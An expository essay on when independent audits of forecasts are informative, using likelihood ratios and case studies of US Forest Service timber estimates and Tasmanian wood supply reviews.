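# When independent audits of forecasts are informative

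## What it means to audit a forecast

A forecast audit is a check, by someone other than the forecaster, of the data, method or assumptions behind a forecast, or of how well the forecast matched what later happened. Governments, investors and regulators commission audits because they have to act on forecasts they didn't make, such as a forest agency's estimate of how much timber its land will yield, an oil company's estimate of how much it can pump from a field, or an AI developer's estimate of how soon its models could become dangerous. They lack the forecaster's staff, records and measurements, so they have to rely on the audit instead.

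Some audits do that job well, but others end in an approval that the auditor would also have given to a badly wrong forecast, so readers learn almost nothing from them.

A forecast is harder to audit than an account of past results. Last year's sales left invoices and bank records that an auditor can compare with the account, but the results in a forecast haven't happened yet. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for this work (IAASB, 2021) describes the evidence behind a forecast's assumptions as "speculative in nature", so the auditor gives no opinion on whether the results will come true. In the standard's model report, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. Accountants call this negative assurance. The auditor also writes that the forecast follows properly from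 the assumptions, and that actual results will probably differ from it, perhaps by a lot. An auditor with good enough evidence may vouch for the assumptions positively, but the default is negative assurance, which is weaker and depends for its value on how thoroughly the auditor looked for problems.

The forecaster also understands the subject more deeply than the auditor, which the IAASB's general standard for assurance work treats as the ordinary case. And the forecaster often benefits from a particular answer. A finance ministry over its deficit limit would like to forecast a quick recovery, and a company raising money would like to forecast a large deposit. Being an outsider does not by itself prevent bias. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) found that governments forecast their budgets no worse than international organisations do, and that the international organisations'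 forecasts are not free of political distortion. A likely reason is that outsiders who lack information rely on the government's own figures, which carry its bias as well as its knowledge.

### Four kinds of check

Auditors of company accounts have long dealt with a milder version of the problem, because many entries in accounts are themselves estimates, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit. The US standard for auditing such estimates is *AS 2501*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. *AS 2501* allows three approaches: test the company's process, develop an independent figure, or look at events after the date of the estimate. The IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)* allows the same three. For forecasts of physical resources and risks, it helps to split the second approach in two, according to whose data the auditor uses. That gives four kinds of check: process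 review, re-estimation, re-measurement and reconciliation.

In a process review, the auditor examines how the forecaster made the forecast but offers no opinion on whether the number is right. This catches arithmetic slips, missing or contradictory assumptions, and unjustified changes of method. The IAASB gives the example of a company that forecasts sales beyond its plant's capacity, in which case the forecast must include the cost of a bigger plant or of subcontracting. A process review cannot catch a false input that passes through an orderly procedure, such as careful records of measurements that field crews took from the wrong trees.

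Re-estimation means that the auditor calculates the quantity afresh from the forecaster's data. It can expose a bad model, a coding error or a biased judgement, but not an error in anything the two calculations share. If the auditor also uses the forecaster's growth rates, agreement between the figures mostly confirms the arithmetic. The PCAOB partly addresses this problem by requiring auditors who base an independent estimate on the company's data, assumptions or methods to test those too.

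In re-measurement, the auditor collects fresh data, such as new field plots, drill cores or model tests. This is the only one of the four that can expose false or unrepresentative data before the outcome arrives. At the Bre-X gold prospect in Indonesia, for example, new drilling discredited an estimate that independent engineers had calculated from the company's samples. Re-measurement is expensive, so auditors usually re-measure only a sample, which introduces sampling error. It also covers only present conditions. Even a perfect count of today's trees doesn't establish how fast they will grow or whether a court will stop the felling.

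Reconciliation compares what the forecaster predicted for a unit with what later happened there. In principle it can detect every kind of error, including those that nobody thought to look for. But it requires waiting for the outcome, and the result can be ambiguous, since a single hit or miss may be luck. Under the PCAOB standard, later events count as evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the estimate, and the standard notes that conditions are more likely to change as time passes. This is a serious restriction for a thirty-year forecast. In practice, an auditor can score the forecast's early years or the same forecaster's older forecasts, and the IAASB lists the accuracy of earlier forecasts among the things an auditor would look into.

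### How much a verdict should move a reader

An informative audit is one whose verdict would probably have differed had the forecast been bad. Probability theory makes this exact. Let a reader start with some odds that a forecast is sound. On hearing that it passed, the reader should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the auditor passes a sound forecast divided by the chance that the auditor passes an unsound one:

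odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

Suppose a reader thinks a forecast is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an auditor passes 95% of sound forecasts and 20% of unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is 4.75, so a pass raises the reader's confidence that the forecast is sound from 50% to about 83%. If a second auditor passes the same share of sound forecasts but 85% of unsound ones, the ratio is about 1.12, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to only about 53%. The auditors differ only in how often they pass unsound forecasts, but their certificates don't show this rate and may be worded identically.

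A failed audit is informative even when the auditor is lenient. The strict auditor fails 5% of sound forecasts and 80% of unsound ones, so a failure lowers confidence that a forecast is sound from 50% to about 6%. The lenient auditor fails 5% of sound forecasts and 15% of unsound ones, so its approval provides almost no information, but a failure still lowers confidence from 50% to 25%.

In practice, readers aren't given these percentages and have to estimate them from the design of the audit. They need to consider which errors the audit could have caught and how wide its tolerance was. The audit tolerance is the largest gap between the auditor's figure and the forecaster's that still counts as agreement. A wide tolerance raises the pass rate for sound and unsound forecasts alike and pushes the ratio towards 1. Under ISA 540, an auditor who uses a range may include only amounts that the evidence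 supports, which guards against a range so wide that any forecast would pass.

Readers also see only published verdicts. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who finds a significant assumption unreasonable may publish an adverse opinion or withdraw. If the forecaster can then hire another auditor, a published pass is weaker evidence that the forecast is sound. Suppose a sound forecast always passes, an unsound one has an independent 20% chance of passing with each strict auditor, and the forecaster can try up to three without disclosing failures. An unsound forecast then has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. A reader who initially gave the forecast a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 67% after seeing a pass, compared with 83% if the forecaster could try only one auditor.

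In theory, checking forecasts against outcomes can also be uninformative. A common test of probability forecasts is calibration, which requires that it rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) recounts a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who showed that someone with no knowledge of the process can pass this test, whatever happens, by randomizing their forecasts in a suitable way. In the simplest case they don't even need to randomize. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning will be calibrated, though their forecasts are useless. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes how Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. If an expert who knows the true process is likely to pass such a test, someone who knows nothing about the process can choose forecasts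 strategically and be likely to pass too, so the test's likelihood ratio against such a forecaster is about 1.

A tester can avoid this problem by assuming something about how the data arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* constructs a test that cannot be gamed if the process is exchangeable, which roughly means that the order of the outcomes carries no information. It is debatable how far these results threaten real audits. The theorems concern a forecaster who tailors a sequence of probability forecasts to a known test, and one who must give a single volume for a named forest has much less room to do this. Even so, a forecaster who knows exactly how the auditor will score can tailor the forecast to the score. The IAASB similarly warns that an auditor who discusses the detail and timing of procedures with the client may make them too predictable to work.

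### Forecasts that hold only under stated conditions

Many official forecasts hold only if stated circumstances, such as the law or the budget, stay as assumed. The IAASB distinguishes a "forecast", which rests on what management expects to happen, from a "projection", which rests wholly or partly on hypothetical assumptions that are not necessarily expected to come true. The auditor does not have to obtain evidence for the hypothetical assumptions, and need only be satisfied that they suit the projection's purpose and are not clearly unrealistic. An approved projection can therefore follow soundly from its assumptions and still be a poor guide to the future. The auditor's model report includes a caution about this, but it is easily lost when someone quotes only the number.

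Reconciling a conditional forecast with the outcome means deciding which part of the error to attribute to the forecaster. For example, the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, assumes that current law and announced policy will continue. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year; the government then raised tariffs and collected $195 billion. The January projection overstated the federal deficit by $101 billion if customs duties are included in the comparison, and understated it by $13 billion if they are excluded. Either figure can be reported honestly, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different view of the forecasters depending on which it was.

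Such adjustments can excuse any error if the forecaster makes them afterwards and at will. The Congressional Budget Office limits this in two ways. It corrects for new legislation using the cost estimates from around the time of enactment, so a bad cost estimate still shows up as an error. And by long convention it counts unusual administrative changes, including tariffs, as projection errors, because their effects are hard to separate from everything else. It also shows the results without customs duties. The office does this reconciliation itself, without an outside auditor, but its method and data are public, so an outsider could repeat it.

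### Why the total can mislead

Suppose an agency expects 100 truckloads of timber from each of four harvest blocks, and the blocks yield 140, 60, 130 and 70. An auditor who compares totals finds a perfect forecast, because both are 400. But the errors for the individual blocks are 40, 40, 30 and 30, an average of 35% of the forecast. Some forecasters divide by each block's actual yield instead, which gives an average of about 40%. Whether these errors matter depends on how the forecast is used. A sawmill that buys from all four blocks may not care, while one that has a contract for the second block gets 60 loads where it planned on 100. The exact total is also weak evidence about next year's accuracy, because nothing in the forecasting method made the errors cancel.

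Large errors can offset each other in real budget forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) reviews the forecasts that the office, an independent UK body, had made for the 2024–25 financial year. In a July 2020 scenario, the office underestimated public spending by £215.8 billion and receipts by £179.8 billion. Borrowing, the difference between them, was therefore only about £36 billion higher than in the scenario. High inflation after 2022 had raised both spending and receipts.

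The Office for Budget Responsibility's March 2024 forecast is more instructive because its errors cancelled within a single figure. Receipts came in almost exactly as forecast. The office divides its misses into policy changes, economic conditions, reclassifications and a remainder it calls forecasting differences. On that breakdown, a stronger economy added about £20 billion to receipts, and forecasting differences took away about £20 billion. The total alone would have given no reason to look for this shortfall, much of which was in self-assessed income tax, probably on partnership income. The office is now reviewing how it forecasts that income.

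Checking units one at a time can miss a bias they share. If twenty blocks each fall 6% short of their forecasts, all of them pass a 10% tolerance, yet twenty misses in the same direction are strong evidence of bias. For this reason, the PCAOB standard requires auditors to look for bias in estimates both individually and in aggregate.

### Six conditions, and two kinds of authority

Whether an audit is informative depends largely on six conditions. The auditor needs access to the data behind the forecast, since even re-estimation is impossible without it. The auditor also needs independence, which includes who chooses and pays the auditor, a question studied in a well-known experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The scope, meaning the question, units and documents that the auditor may examine, has to include the places where the forecast could be wrong. The auditor has to test the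 forecast unit by unit. The forecast has to be definite enough that somebody can later score it against an outcome, with its conditions written down in advance. Finally, somebody needs to have authority.

If an audit fails to meet one condition, meeting the others may not be enough. For example, an auditor with full data but a narrow scope may thoroughly check the wrong thing. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who is prevented from carrying out a procedure they consider necessary must either withdraw or decline to give an opinion and describe the limitation. Many auditors outside accountancy have no such rule.

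Authority in an audit covers two different powers. Authority to obtain evidence is the auditor's power to demand data, site visits or tests that the forecaster would rather withhold. It directly affects the likelihood ratio, because a forecaster who can hold back the one damaging sample will get more unsound forecasts through. Authority to act is the power of the auditor, or of a body that receives the audit, to force a correction or impose a penalty. This power does not improve the evidence by itself. It can get a bad forecast fixed, but it also gives the forecaster a reason to hide things, for instance by writing less down, steering visitors to the best sites or bargaining over scope. An audit regime with heavy penalties and weak powers of inspection could well leave readers worse informed than one with no penalties at all. Under a regime with strong powers of inspection and weak penalties,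 the auditor can see everything and report it accurately while the forecaster carries on as before.

The prospect of an audit can also improve a forecast before it is published. Forecasters who expect a competent outsider to check their assumptions have reason to drop any that would embarrass them. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) looked for this effect in 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, using differences in when countries introduced independent fiscal institutions (public bodies that scrutinise the government's budget). Errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending all fell. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while budget forecasts took four or five. Metz and colleagues interpret the gradual improvement as consistent with governments coming to care about their reputation under sustained scrutiny. That seems plausible,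 though some of these institutions, including the British one, produce the official forecast themselves, so part of the gain may come from a change of forecaster.

If the expectation of an audit does improve forecasts, readers learn less from a pass, because more of the forecasts are sound to begin with. Where that expectation has raised the share of sound forecasts to 90%, a pass from the strict auditor raises a reader's confidence that a forecast is sound only from 90% to about 98%. A reader who judged the audit by its verdicts alone would undervalue it, because they would miss the improvement it had already caused.

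## US national forests: timber estimates checked forest by forest

The US Forest Service manages each national forest under its own plan. From the 1980s these plans included an allowable sale quantity, an estimate of the most timber the agency could sell from the forest over ten years without impairing other uses, such as recreation and wildlife habitat. By the early 1990s the agency was selling far less than this from some forests, and Senator Dale Bumpers asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, to find out why. GAO's report, *Factors Affecting Timber Sales in Five National Forests* (1994), compares the estimate with actual sales for each forest separately, which makes it a reconciliation by unit. The hard part was working out how much of each gap came from a bad estimate and how much from later events.

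### How the Forest Service calculated the quantity

A national forest's planning team began with an inventory of the species, age, size, number and location of the forest's trees. Crews measured sample tracts and used aerial photographs to extend the results to the rest of the forest. The team then excluded land where the law barred logging, where trees could not start regrowing within five years of a harvest, or where logging would do irreversible damage. For the remaining land, it needed yield tables, which give the expected volume of timber in each type of stand at each age.

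The basic arithmetic is simple. Brown, O'Laughlin and Harris (1993), in *Allowable Sale Quantity (ASQ) of Timber as a Focal Point*, describe it as the volume of timber standing on suitable land divided by the rotation, which is the planned number of years between a stand's formation and its final cutting:

annual quantity = standing volume / rotation

A forest with 100 million board feet and a fifty-year rotation could therefore sell 2 million a year. (A board foot is a piece of wood a foot square and an inch thick.) If the forest holds only 80 million, it could sell 1.6 million a year. If it does hold 100 million but its trees need sixty years, it could sell about 1.7 million.

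The law generally forbids the Forest Service to sell more timber from a national forest now than it could sell from that forest at any time in the future. But it lets planners raise today's harvest to reflect the extra growth they expect from replanting, thinning and brush control. Part of the permitted harvest can therefore depend on trees that nobody has planted yet, and on Congress paying for decades of work. If the work isn't done or the money isn't provided, the Forest Service is supposed to reduce the harvest at the end of the planning period.

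Planners combined all this in FORPLAN, the Forest Service's main computer model for planning. FORPLAN took in growth rates, timber prices, harvest goals and other data, and searched for the logging schedule and division of land that would produce the greatest value within limits the planners had set. *Forest Service Planning*, a study of the agency's methods, finds that the planning system was tilted towards timber, partly because FORPLAN was derived from an earlier model for scheduling timber harvests. Planners ran FORPLAN for several alternatives, some favouring timber and others wildlife or recreation, and each had its own allowable sale quantity. The regional forester then approved one alternative. The published figure therefore combined an estimate of what the land could produce with a decision about how to use it, and only the estimate could be right or wrong.

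### A ceiling or a promise

The Forest Service generally treated the quantity as a ceiling. Its regulations defined it as timber that "may be sold", and no law required the agency to offer all of it. In 1991 a federal court in Georgia called the quantity "merely a ceiling", although the outcome of the case depended on other questions.

The timber industry often read the quantity in a forest plan as a promise. Thomas Lundquist, a lawyer for the industry, argued that the regulations obliged the agency to offer the full quantity. He said that companies and towns had invested in reliance on the plans, and that detailed timber planning was a waste of money if it did not determine the supply. Brown and colleagues describe both readings and show that the agency wavered between them. In April 1990 its associate chief assured an industry group that the Forest Service was committed to offering the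 full quantity. In 1992 its chief, Dale Robertson, told Bumpers that the quantity was an upper level, "providing all of the assumptions in the Plan hold true", which makes it a conditional forecast.

An auditor who accepts the industry's reading can judge the quantity by comparing it with sales. But if the quantity is a ceiling, as the agency reads it, low sales prove very little, since a forest that sells 20 million board feet under a ceiling of 100 million may still have been able to supply all 100 million. To show that the ceiling was too high, the auditor would need evidence about the forest, such as stands that hold less wood than listed in the inventory or grow more slowly than projected in the yield tables.

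### What GAO found in five forests

GAO conducted its review from August 1993 to August 1994. It chose the two Forest Service regions that had sold the most timber in 1993, and picked forests within them mainly because they were close to the regional offices. It added Ouachita, in Arkansas, because that forest had adopted a new management approach early. Because the five forests were chosen this way, their results can't be generalized to the roughly 120 planning units in the national system.

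GAO interviewed Forest Service officials at every level and reviewed forest plans, budget requests and monitoring reports. It took the allowable sale quantities from the plans and asked officials how they had arrived at them. It did not evaluate the underlying calculations, rerun FORPLAN or measure new field plots. The table gives GAO's figures in millions of board feet, along with the share sold, which is calculated from them.

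| Forest | Average annual quantity | Sold 1991 | Sold 1992 | Sold 1993 | Share sold, 1991–93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deschutes (Oregon) | 97.8 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 12.7 | 20% |
| Gifford Pinchot (Washington) | 334.0 | 110.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 14% |
| Mt. Hood (Oregon) | 189.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 38.1 | 21% |
| Chattahoochee-Oconee (Georgia) | 101.5 | 63.3 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55% |
| Ouachita (Arkansas) | 146.7 | 39.8 | 95.8 | 131.2 | 61% |

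The five forests together sold 29% of their combined quantity, but the share varied widely. The three north-western forests each sold between 14% and 21%, while the two southern ones sold more than half. Over the period, Ouachita's sales more than tripled and Gifford Pinchot's fell by 87%.

The choice of years also affects the result. The quantity limits sales over ten years, so a forest may exceed the annual average in some of them. Ouachita did so in 1987 and 1988, selling 210.4 and 188.0 million board feet when its quantity was 159.0 million. Over 1987–93 it averaged about 126 million a year, or 86% of the lower quantity it adopted in 1990, but it looks much worse on 1991–93 alone. Chattahoochee-Oconee looks bad over any period, because it fell short every year from 1986 and averaged 58% of its quantity. After an appeal in 1986, officials had agreed to limit its average sales to 87 million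 board feet, but the most it sold in any year was 73.5 million.

### Bad estimates and changed circumstances

Some of the causes that officials described were plainly errors in the estimates. At Deschutes, planners had based the inventory on an average volume that may have been accurate for the forest as a whole but was too high for the areas where they were preparing sales. An auditor who checked the forest's total could have found nothing wrong, because even a single forest was too large a unit to reveal the error. Deschutes began introducing a redesigned inventory in 1993.

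At Chattahoochee-Oconee, planners had counted every potentially saleable tree among about forty species, but then found that buyers wanted only some of them. They had also counted timber beside scenic routes where they could not harvest fully. Officials at Gifford Pinchot believed they might have overestimated the land available for timber, because the forest-wide figures did not account for some wildlife habitat, sensitive plants and campgrounds that staff later found on the ground.

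Other causes arose after the planners had made their estimates. In mid-1990 the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced that it would list the northern spotted owl as a threatened species. Environmental groups challenged the government's management of the owl's habitat, and on 23 May 1991 a court injunction halted many harvests in the three north-western forests. Forest Service officials said that this injunction and similar legal challenges were the main reason for the gap in the region. They are probably right, but the forests put their quantities into effect in fiscal year 1991, after the owl announcement. They began the ten-year period with figures that were already out of date, which was partly a failure to revise the forecast.

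Costs are harder to classify. At Mt. Hood, the cost of preparing sales and administering harvests more than tripled in two years, rising by 39% between 1990 and 1991 and by another 147% the next year. Some of the increase came from moving harvests out of owl habitat to comply with court orders. But officials also said they had underestimated these costs in their budget requests, and that surveys of rare species and historic sites had taken longer than expected. At Chattahoochee-Oconee, costs rose by about 36% between 1988 and 1993, partly because the forest was shifting from clearcutting to methods that require staff to mark each tree for harvest.

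GAO listed these causes without saying how many board feet each one explained. Even with perfect information, the split would depend on the order in which the auditor accounted for them. Suppose a plan projects 100 units of timber, but the inventory is 25% too high and the forest can supply only 80. An injunction then closes three-quarters of the land, so sales are 20, which is 80 below the plan. If the auditor corrects the inventory before applying the injunction, the bad estimate explains 20 units of the gap and the injunction 60. If the auditor applies the injunction first, it explains 75 units and the bad estimate only 5. Both calculations are correct, so a forecaster who can choose between them afterwards will prefer the second.

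The injunction also limited the evidence on whether the timber inventory was accurate. Forest Service crews mark and measure timber when they prepare a sale, so if a sale was halted, the measurement that would have revealed an inventory error may never have been made. An auditor could still have compared the volumes crews measured in the sales that went ahead with the volumes the plan assumed for the same ground, but GAO's report contains no such comparison.

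GAO relied on what officials said, and officials had an obvious reason to blame owl protection rather than their own inventories. Their admissions about species and average volumes are more convincing because they reflected badly on their own agency. The owl explanation also has some support from a new plan for the region, which an interagency team produced in April 1994. The plan gave the three north-western forests a "probable sale quantity" of 157 million board feet a year, compared with their combined allowable quantity of 621 million. GAO attributes the difference mainly to the smaller area the new plan set aside for timber. This suggests that owl protection could account for most of the shortfall, but it doesn't show whether 621 million would have been realistic on the original area.

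The new measure is easier to audit because it is a best assessment of how much timber is likely to be available for sale. Sales well below it therefore count against the forecaster.

GAO concluded that shortfalls "should be expected" given the uncertainties, and it described the quantity as a planning "snapshot" that events can quickly overtake. The size of the gap is almost uninformative about whether the north-western estimates were sound, because the injunction would have cut sales sharply even if every inventory had been perfect. The specific errors that officials described are much better evidence.

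*You can't cut them all*, a High Country News summary of the report, omits most of this caution. It says GAO found that the Forest Service had "drastically overestimated" how many trees it could cut and had "exaggerated" its quantities. GAO used neither expression and had no basis for them, because it had not examined the calculations. The summary also treats owl protection as a source of "further inaccuracies", although this was a change in the rules rather than a mistake by the forecaster. It says Deschutes had only 2.7 million board feet available for logging in 1993, but GAO's table shows 12.7 million sold, so High Country News probably dropped a digit.

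### Randal O'Toole's reviews of forest plans

GAO did not examine the calculations, but Randal O'Toole, a private consultant with no official powers, had spent much of the 1980s doing so. O'Toole, a forestry graduate, ran a small Oregon firm called Cascade Holistic Economic Consultants, whose customers were environmental groups and state agencies. Clinton St. Quarterly (1984), a Portland magazine, reported that he worked through the computer data behind federal forest plans, including FORPLAN runs, looking for questionable practices and statistics.

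O'Toole told the magazine that Forest Service data typically underestimated the cost of replanting and overestimated how much wood the second growth would produce. The second error is in the yield tables, and it can do harm immediately. The rules tie today's harvest to what the forest can sustain later, so optimistic figures for future trees allow the agency to cut more of the existing ones. O'Toole also said he had seen FORPLAN runs that recommended cutting an entire forest within a decade, which would have been illegal. The magazine doesn't name the forest, and a trial run of a model is not an adopted plan, so this story is weak evidence about the agency's published quantities.

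By 1988, when O'Toole published *Reforming the Forest Service*, his case for replacing the planning system, his firm had reviewed 45 forest plans. All 45 assumed timber prices 15% to 100% higher than the industry had bid in 1986. Planners at Beaverhead National Forest assumed a current average price higher than the Forest Service had received in any year, and assumed it would grow by several per cent a year for fifty years. Higher prices make poor land look worth logging, so they can raise the optimal timber output calculated with a model like FORPLAN.

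A single year's bids are a poor test of a price assumption that covers decades. Still, 45 errors in the same direction would be very unlikely if the planners had made independent, honest mistakes. The plans were not independent, since they followed common guidance, and O'Toole thought the agency's funding pushed them all the same way. A 1930 law allowed the Forest Service to keep part of its timber receipts to pay for replanting, and depending on the forest, up to half of this and similar funds went on overheads. The agency therefore had a financial reason to favour plans with more timber sales. O'Toole argued that people and policies that enlarged the budget tended to survive, but he did not accuse officials of dishonesty. Planners also came under political pressure in 1983, when John Crowell, the assistant secretary of agriculture and a former timber industry lawyer, issued regulations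 that required them to revise their plans to increase production.

Environmental groups funded O'Toole's reviews and had little reason to pay for a finding that a forest could supply more timber than its plan allowed. His reviews were therefore likely to catch errors that overstated the harvest and could easily miss errors that understated it. But his claims about prices were specific enough that anyone with the plans and the bid records could check them.

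It is much less clear whether O'Toole's reviews changed any plans. Rick Ullrich, an economist at Willamette National Forest, disputed some of his interpretations but told Clinton St. Quarterly that O'Toole had "probably made us do a better job." O'Toole said that planners at Lassen National Forest in California asked him to look at their plan so that they could fix the mistakes before environmental groups saw it. Expecting an audit seems to have helped, but this evidence comes from O'Toole himself and one friendly opponent. Neither the magazine nor O'Toole's 1988 article identifies a forest that lowered its allowable sale quantity because of a review.

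Even a forest's own staff had trouble lowering the allowable quantity. In 1991 the supervisor of Lolo National Forest in Montana announced, based on an extensive monitoring study, that sales over the next five years would be less than half that quantity. The plan had assumed that all 1.24 million acres classed as suitable would be available for harvest, but the supervisor reported that this no longer held in at least four cases. Robertson replied that monitoring results were not enough to justify such a sweeping change, and that the plan would stand until the forest formally amended it. Brown and colleagues note that a significant amendment could take several years. At Wasatch-Cache National Forest in Utah, a draft monitoring report also found the quantity unsustainable, and headquarters told managers to keep scheduling as much of it for sale as the plan's environmental standards allowed.

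Requiring a formal amendment was defensible because the environmental analysis and public comment stop a local manager from rewriting a public plan alone. But the published number could stay in force for years after the people responsible for it stopped believing it. Brown and colleagues suggested that planners publish a range instead of a single figure, and recommended a quicker way to amend the quantity.

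### Annual sales targets in 2026

GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Timber Sale Management* (2026) reports that the Forest Service missed its national target for timber sales in every fiscal year from 2014 to 2024, selling about 90% of it on average. This doesn't show that the agency's forecasting has improved since the 1990s, when the five forests sold 29% of their allowable quantity. The agency sets its target as a goal for one year at a time, whereas the allowable quantity was a ten-year limit derived from a forest plan.

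The agency's way of counting sales also makes the result look slightly better than it is. It credits timber towards the target when a buyer signs the contract, but the buyer may have several years to cut it, so timber that never reaches a mill can still count. For example, after three wildfires in 2020, Willamette National Forest had to modify or cancel more than twenty sale contracts.

As in 1994, GAO learned about the causes mainly from officials. It interviewed staff at headquarters, in all nine regions and at seven forests, including Deschutes, Gifford Pinchot and Ouachita. They blamed staff shortages, slow surveys and consultations, lawsuits, unsold timber and wildfires. The Forest Service then lost about a fifth of its workforce in 2025, the same year the president ordered an increase in timber production.

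This time GAO checked one of the explanations, litigation, against the agency's project data. It found that opponents had taken about 4% of timber-related projects to court, on average, between 2015 and 2024. Litigation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the national shortfall. However, the 4% is a share of projects, not board feet, and the cases were concentrated in certain regions. One injunction delayed sales on six forests for about eleven months. Staff may also spend longer on environmental reviews because they fear lawsuits, even when nobody sues.

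Officials at headquarters and in the region with the most litigation told GAO that they consider delays from lawsuits when they set targets. If a target already allows for the usual number of lawsuits, then lawsuits can explain missing it only if there were more than usual.

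## Tasmania: several reviews of one wood supply forecast

GAO hadn't examined the Forest Service's calculations, so it could say little about whether the estimates were sound. In the Australian state of Tasmania, outside reviewers did examine the calculations, and between June 2011 and June 2012 they wrote four reports on how much timber the state's public forests could supply. Two found the forecasting methods consistent with best practice. In the third, Jonathan West, who chaired a government-appointed group, wrote that the forest agency had committed itself to cutting native forest at about double the sustainable rate. Ian Ferguson, an emeritus professor of forest science at the University of Melbourne, wrote the fourth and could find no rational basis for West's claim. A parliamentary committee then tried to settle the dispute. The Tasmanian Legislative Council's *Report of the Tasmanian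 Forests Intergovernmental Agreement Independent Verification Group* (2012) contains the committee's findings and Ferguson's review. West and Ferguson agreed on most of the facts but reached opposite conclusions, mainly because West counted only native forest and Ferguson also counted plantations.

### The forecast and the law

Forestry Tasmania, the state-owned business that managed the public production forests, had to recalculate its sustainable yield every five years under a 1997 agreement between the Australian and Tasmanian governments. Sustainable yield is the amount of timber that a manager can keep cutting without reducing the forest's long-term capacity to produce it. Forestry Tasmania calculated it for high-quality eucalypt sawlogs, which are at least 3.6 metres long and 30 centimetres across at the narrow end, with few defects. The forecast in force in 2012 was made in 2007 and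 covered the following 90 years, about as long as a native eucalypt forest there takes to grow back to sawlog size.

The agency now calls itself Sustainable Timber Tasmania, and its method has changed little. Its *Sustainable high quality eucalypt sawlog supply* (2022) describes the steps. Planners map the land open to logging, deduct the parts that crews probably won't be able to cut, and use measured plots, growth models and past harvests to estimate how much of each product a hectare of each forest type will yield. A computer model then searches for a harvest schedule that meets the supply targets and other constraints. The forest should be able to produce at least as much at the end of the 90 years as at the start.

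Ferguson regarded a sustainable yield as a long-run limit on harvests. But Tasmanian law also required Forestry Tasmania to make at least 300,000 cubic metres of high-quality sawlogs and veneer logs available each year, so that sawmills would have the confidence to invest. It didn't have to sell them all, and from 1997 the actual harvest averaged 288,000 cubic metres a year.

In Ferguson's view, this minimum had become a major constraint on the forecast, perhaps the main one. Governments had repeatedly moved native forest into reserves and paid for plantations to replace the lost timber. Planners still had to reach 300,000, and regrowing native forest could supply only a limited amount, so plantations had to make up the difference. The law had largely fixed the total in advance, so an auditor could learn little about the forest from it and more from the share assigned to plantations. In 2007,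 about 88% of the plantation estate was too young for routine measurement, so the agency relied on field estimates of how well trees would grow on each site.

### Comparing each coupe with its forecast

Forestry Tasmania divided its forest into harvesting blocks called coupes. Bob Gordon, its managing director, told a Tasmanian Legislative Council committee that for each coupe harvested, the agency compared the area cut with the area planned, and the volume of each product per hectare with the volume expected. His colleague John Hickey told the same hearing that staff reviewed five years of these results at a time, for 91 classes of forest, and used them to adjust the next forecast (*Inquiry into the Tasmanian Forests Intergovernmental Agreement Independent Verification Group*, 2012).

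Comparing area and volume per hectare separately helps to show where an error came from. Suppose planners expect 40 cubic metres a hectare from a 50-hectare coupe, for a total of 2,000. Crews find an unmapped stream and a steep slope, cut only 40 hectares, and get 36 cubic metres from each hectare, for a total of 1,440. The ratio of actual to forecast is 0.8 for area and 0.9 for volume per hectare, so the coupe yields 0.72 of the forecast volume. One such result could be due to chance. If a hundred coupes in the same class show similar ratios, planners can apply them as discounts to uncut coupes.

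This kind of reconciliation also avoids the problem that made the American sales figures hard to interpret. When a sawmill closes, the agency sells less timber, but the volume per hectare on the coupes it does cut still shows whether the forecast was right. The maps overstated the usable area, but by a fairly steady amount that planners could allow for. The average area discount was about 24% by 2012 and had hardly changed since 2007, although it had risen in some districts and fallen in others.

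However, the agency chooses which coupes to cut, so the results may not represent the rest of the forest. In 2012 the results also provided almost no information about the plantations, because most were still years from harvest.

### Two reviews of the method

In 2011 environmental groups and the timber industry were negotiating over new reserves, and their agreement called for an outside check on the agency's figures. Professors Brack and Vanclay reviewed the agency's yield systems that June. They concluded, in passages that Ferguson quotes, that the inventory, mapped areas and simulations conformed to best practice, and that the negotiators could use the agency's scenarios to compare their options. They would not vouch for a precise long-term yield in any of the three scenarios, because it depended on requirements that nobody had yet specified, including how widely to disperse the coupes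 and how to protect the endangered swift parrot.

Their report was a process review, which suited the negotiators because they were choosing between scenarios and could tolerate an error that affected every scenario equally. But it was weak evidence that the forest could supply 300,000 cubic metres a year, because Brack and Vanclay had declined to confirm any exact figure.

The Australian and Tasmanian governments then set up the Independent Verification Group, chaired by West. It spent about five months checking both sides' claims about conservation and wood supply. Two University of Melbourne researchers did the wood supply work and reported it in *Review of Tasmanian Forest Estate Wood Supply Scenarios* (Burgman and Robinson, 2012). They corrected biases in the predicted volumes for individual areas under negotiation and estimated yields for several scenarios, some with plantations and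 some without. This was re-estimation, but it relied heavily on the forecaster, Forestry Tasmania. By West's account, the agency's staff ran the models on its own computers with its own data.

Burgman and Robinson found the agency's yield system "reasonably accurate" for sawlogs and pulpwood, provided that the agency raised its safety margin above 10% and that its area and volume discounts were appropriate. They added the second condition because they hadn't had time to verify the discounts themselves. This was a serious gap, because the discounts came from the coupe comparisons, which were the best evidence of whether past forecasts had been right.

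The safety margin is called headroom. Discounts correct for losses that the agency can measure, such as strips of forest that crews must leave beside streams. Headroom is volume held back against losses it can't foresee, such as stricter conservation rules. Burgman and Robinson gave an example in which an area discount of 20% leaves 80% of the timber, and headroom of 30% then leaves 70% of that:

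0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The combined cut is therefore 44%, rather than the 50% one would get by adding the two percentages.

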